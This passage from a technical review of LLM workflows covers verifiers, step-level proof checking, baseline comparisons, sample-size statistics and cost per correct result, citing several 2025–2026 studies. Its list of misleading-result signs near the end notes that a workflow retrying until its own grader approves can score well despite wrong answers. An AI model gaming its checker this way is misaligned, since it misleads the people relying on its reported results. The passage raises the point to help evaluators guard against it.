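Much of the gain on hard problems came from writing a new plan after a failure, as the last row shows. It is less clear how much the checks contributed without replanning. According to the paper, the model in those runs neither re-executed a step nor wrote a new plan after a failed check. Yet general checks still raised the score on school mathematics to 82.0%, 25 points more than the plan without checks. The model probably did retry within some steps, so the test does not cleanly separate the effect of checking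 from that of extra attempts.

The planner's tests were both better and stricter than the general checks. On the hard coding problems, the general checks passed every wrong final answer. The planner's tests passed wrong answers on only 23% of tasks, but they also rejected right answers on 22% of tasks, more than half of all the right answers. On olympiad mathematics, 55% of tasks still ended with a wrong answer that had passed the tests. Every subtask can pass its tests even if the final answer is wrong, so these workflows still need a check on the whole result. Xu and colleagues did not try using the same kind of tests only at the end, so their results do not show which placement is better.

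Xu and Tai (2026), in *Meta-Agent*, also report a large effect from checking. Their system designs a team of agents for each task, checks the design, and then checks the agents' outputs as they work. With GPT-4o mini, removing verification lowered accuracy on a reading-comprehension benchmark from 82.7% to 75.6%, a larger drop than removing any of three other parts caused. But this test removed parts of the design phase, so it does not isolate the effect of checking intermediate outputs. Each score also comes from a single run.

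### Is one step easier to judge than the whole?

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested whether a checker is more accurate when it concentrates on one step. GPT-5.4 mini looked for wrong steps in 200 finished solutions to competition mathematics problems, containing 1,860 steps in total. No later work depended on the checks, so the test measured only their accuracy.

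When the model checked each step in a separate call, with the whole solution provided, a larger share of its objections were right than when it judged the whole solution in one call, but it missed more errors. It needed six rounds of step-by-step checking, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many wrong steps as the single call did.

The model did worse on both counts when it was shown only the problem and a single step. Part of this loss comes from the scoring, which also counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier error, and a checker that cannot see the earlier steps cannot detect this.

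A third method worked better than either. A model rewrote the solution as self-contained blocks, each with its assumptions, conclusion and the argument connecting them. It checked each block separately, and a final model call compared all the objections with the original solution. After eight rounds, this method found roughly 90% of wrong steps, about the same as whole-solution checking, and raised 28% fewer false objections per solution.

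There were about as many blocks as original steps, so the number of calls does not explain the improvement. The final comparison was essential, because the method did worse than judging the whole solution in one call when the last call had to accept every objection. A subtask workflow could copy both features by having each worker state its assumptions and conclusion, and by letting the final verifier overrule objections from the step checks.

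The method also did better on research-level proofs that mathematicians had refereed. With GPT-5.5 and one round of checking, it found 66% of the errors the referees had identified, while whole-proof checking found 54%. The share of objections that were right was similar for both methods. There were only 24 such errors in the 16 proofs, so the difference is about three errors.

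## How can one find out whether a workflow helps on a given task?

A developer can test whether a workflow helps by comparing its results with those of several simpler systems on the same few hundred tasks. The developer can then remove one part of the workflow at a time to see which part produces any gain.

### A test in six steps

The developer first needs realistic tasks and a reliable way to grade the results. Some of the tasks are for improving the prompts, and the rest are for the final test only. It is also best to decide in advance how large a gain would justify the extra cost, and which resource to hold equal, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends. The test then has six steps:

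1. Write the strongest single prompt. It should include the workflow's instructions, examples and list of steps, and go through as many revisions as the workflow's prompts did.
2. Build a single-context agent with the same tools, and let it work until it finishes.
3. Apply self-consistency to the single prompt, with as many samples as the workflow's token cost allows. If the answers are free text, one more call can read all the samples and write a final answer.
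4. Run every system on the same test tasks, using the same model.
5. Remove only the verifier from the workflow and run it again.
6. Put the verifier back, merge the subtasks into one prompt, and keep the same tools and number of retries.

The table shows invented results, in percent, for the full workflow, the two versions from steps 5 and 6, and the single prompt.

| | Without verifier | With verifier |
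|---|---|---|
| One prompt listing the steps | 70 | 76 |
| Separate subtasks | 71 | 78 |

The full workflow beats the single prompt by 8 points. The verifier adds 6 or 7 of those points and splitting adds only 1 or 2, so the developer could keep the verifier and drop most of the calls.

A verifier that triggers retries also gives the workflow extra attempts. To separate the effect of the verifier's judgments from the effect of the extra attempts, the developer can run a version that rejects the same share of outputs at random.

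### How many tasks are enough?

When two systems run on the same tasks, only the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. If neither is better, each of these tasks is like a fair coin toss. McNemar's test calculates how often fair tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

Suppose a workflow's true success rate is 5 percentage points higher than a single prompt's, and exactly one of the two succeeds on 15% of tasks. In a test of 100 tasks, the workflow would typically succeed alone on 10 and the single prompt alone on 5. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur 30% of the time. To reach the usual 5% significance threshold, the workflow would have to succeed alone on at least 12 of those 15 tasks, which it would do only 21% of the time.

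The number of tasks needed depends on the gap g and the share of tasks d on which the systems disagree. For small gaps, the formula in Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, is approximately

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / g² = 7.85 × d / g²

The 1.96 sets the 5% threshold, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size (80% power). Detecting a 5-point gap with 15% disagreement requires 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or about 470 tasks.

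| Real gap | Tasks needed at 15% disagreement | Tasks needed at 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,900 | 5,900 |
| 5 points | 470 | 940 |
| 10 points | 120 | 240 |

With 100 tasks and 15% disagreement, the smallest gap a test can detect with 80% power is about 11 points. Many gains in published comparisons of workflows are smaller.

Comparing many systems makes the problem worse, because some pairs will differ by chance. *GameEngineBench* (2026) compares 11 model configurations on 110 programming tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 21 tasks that GPT-5.5 missed and missed 8 that GPT-5.5 solved, a gap of 12 points. That gap would pass the 5% threshold on its own (p = 0.024), but after a correction for all 55 pairwise comparisons it counts as a tie (p = 0.48), as do the gaps between 27 other pairs. A developer can keep the correction small by choosing the one or two most important comparisons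 before the test.

Similar tasks also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks. If tasks come in groups of m and the differences between the systems have a correlation of ρ within a group, the required number of tasks grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten questions about each document and a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises from the 470 tasks to about 890. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, between models 6.6 points apart, accounting for groups of questions on the same subject raised the requirement from 432 questions to 13,621.

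### How many runs does each system need?

The same system can score differently each time it runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports ten runs of each of twelve agent setups on 500 software tasks. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero should remove the randomness, but the scores still varied.

The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per system, and detecting a 5-point improvement takes two. These figures account only for randomness between runs on the same 500 tasks, not for whether the gain would hold on other tasks. Running 500 tasks once therefore usually gives a better estimate of average accuracy than running 100 tasks five times. Averaging any repeated runs for each task before comparing systems avoids counting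 five runs of one task as five independent tasks.

Measuring consistency requires repeated runs. One agent in the study, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% in all five. A workflow that leaves the average unchanged could still be worthwhile if it raises the share of tasks solved every time.

### Measuring a verifier with planted errors

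To measure a verifier, a developer can take outputs that a person has confirmed are correct, add one error to each output in half of the set, and mix the two halves. The verifier's catch rate, c, is the share of flawed outputs it rejects, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct outputs it rejects.

Suppose that in a test, the verifier rejects 80 of 100 wrong outputs and 10 of 100 correct ones, so 80 of its 90 rejections (89%) are justified. If only 5% of the workflow's real outputs are wrong, 1,000 outputs will contain 50 wrong ones and 950 correct ones. At the same rates, the verifier will reject 40 wrong outputs and 95 correct ones, so only 30% of its rejections will be justified. It will still lower the share of accepted outputs that are wrong from 5% to 1.2%.

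If the real error rate is unknown, the developer can estimate it from the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, a. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction:

share of outputs that are right = (a + c − 1) / (c − f)

In the example, the verifier accepts 86.5% of outputs, and the formula gives (0.865 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or 95%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the measured rates. For one verifier with a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, Lee and colleagues calculate that a 95% interval less than 10 percentage points wide requires about 200 labelled examples, even with unlimited unlabelled outputs.

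Testing a final check on correct outputs matters as much as testing it on flawed ones. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) changed single figures in company accounts by 0.5% to 20% and asked models to find inconsistencies. In nine of fourteen model runs, the model flagged 95% to 100% of the unaltered accounts, so a high catch rate in those runs was almost no evidence that the model could tell altered accounts from unaltered ones. One run had no false alarms on 43 unaltered accounts, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 8%.

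That model caught every planted error when the altered figures had unusual decimals, but only 79% when Panda rounded them like the other figures. Planted errors can also be easy to spot because they don't fit the context. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a model insert contradictions into research papers, and human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit the surrounding sentences.

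The best errors to plant are therefore ones the workflow has made before, including omissions, which *Critical or Compliant?* found the hardest to detect. Detection rates can also depend on where an error came from. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of false references, GPT-5.1 caught 89% of those from real-world sources but only 66% of those it had generated itself.

Catch and false-alarm rates can also vary with the difficulty of the task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that using separate rates for each software issue, instead of one average, cut the error in predicted success from 5.35 to 2.74 points.

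A model that grades the final comparison needs the same test, with its error rates measured separately for each system. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded biology answers from two models. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. The grader was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they came from Gemma, so applying one correction to both models widened the false gap to 33 points.

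### What does a correct result cost?

A fair cost comparison counts the input tokens of every call, because later calls include the task and earlier outputs again. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) counts them for all calls, including verification, and applies the same price list to every system.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines the cost of a correct answer as the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. For a workflow with a verifier, the divisor should be the share of tasks whose result is both correct and accepted.

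In this example, the task is 2,000 tokens long and the workflow has four calls, the last of which is the verifier. Each call reads the task and all earlier outputs, then writes 1,000 tokens. The calls therefore read 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, or 14,000 in total. The table uses invented success rates and the GPT-5.5 prices in *TraceBench* (2026), which are $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

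| | Single prompt | Workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per task | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Output tokens per task | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.13 | $0.19 |
| Correct results accepted, per 100 tasks | 45 | 80 |
| Wrong results accepted, per 100 tasks | 55 | 6 |
| Cost per correct accepted result | $0.29 | $0.24 |

The workflow costs 46% more per task but 18% less per correct accepted result. If each call's prompt begins with the same text as the previous one, the provider may charge a tenth of the normal price for the repeated part. That would lower the workflow's cost to about $0.15 per task.

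These figures leave out the harm from wrong results. If each accepted error costs $1 to fix, the cost per correct result rises to $1.51 for the single prompt and $0.31 for the workflow. The total should also include time spent reviewing rejected results.

In the example, the developer also has to choose whether the baseline should match the workflow's tokens or its cost. The workflow uses 18,000 tokens, as many as three runs of the single prompt, but it costs $0.19, only as much as about one and a half runs, because most of its tokens are cheap input. A vote among three runs is the safer baseline for claiming a gain, since it uses at least as many tokens as the workflow and costs at least as much.

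The developer should measure delay separately, because each call in a chain has to wait for the one before it, while the samples for a vote can run at the same time. The measurements should include the slowest runs as well as the typical ones, because retries can make a few tasks take much longer.

### Signs of a misleading result

A reported gain deserves less trust if any of these apply:

- The baseline prompt is weak, as Huang and colleagues found when they re-examined a reported gain from self-correction.
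- The developer revised only the workflow's prompts, or revised them using the test tasks.
- The grader comes from the same model family as the workflow's model, or is also its verifier. A workflow that retries until its grader approves will score well even if the grader is wrong. A second grader from another family can help, since *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlapped by only 16% to 21% on average.
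- The published score is the best of several runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs will be about 2.3 points above the average.
- Failed calls are missing from the results. In Song's review experiment, 8 of the 14 failed sessions came from just one of the ten conditions, so leaving them out mainly flatters that condition.
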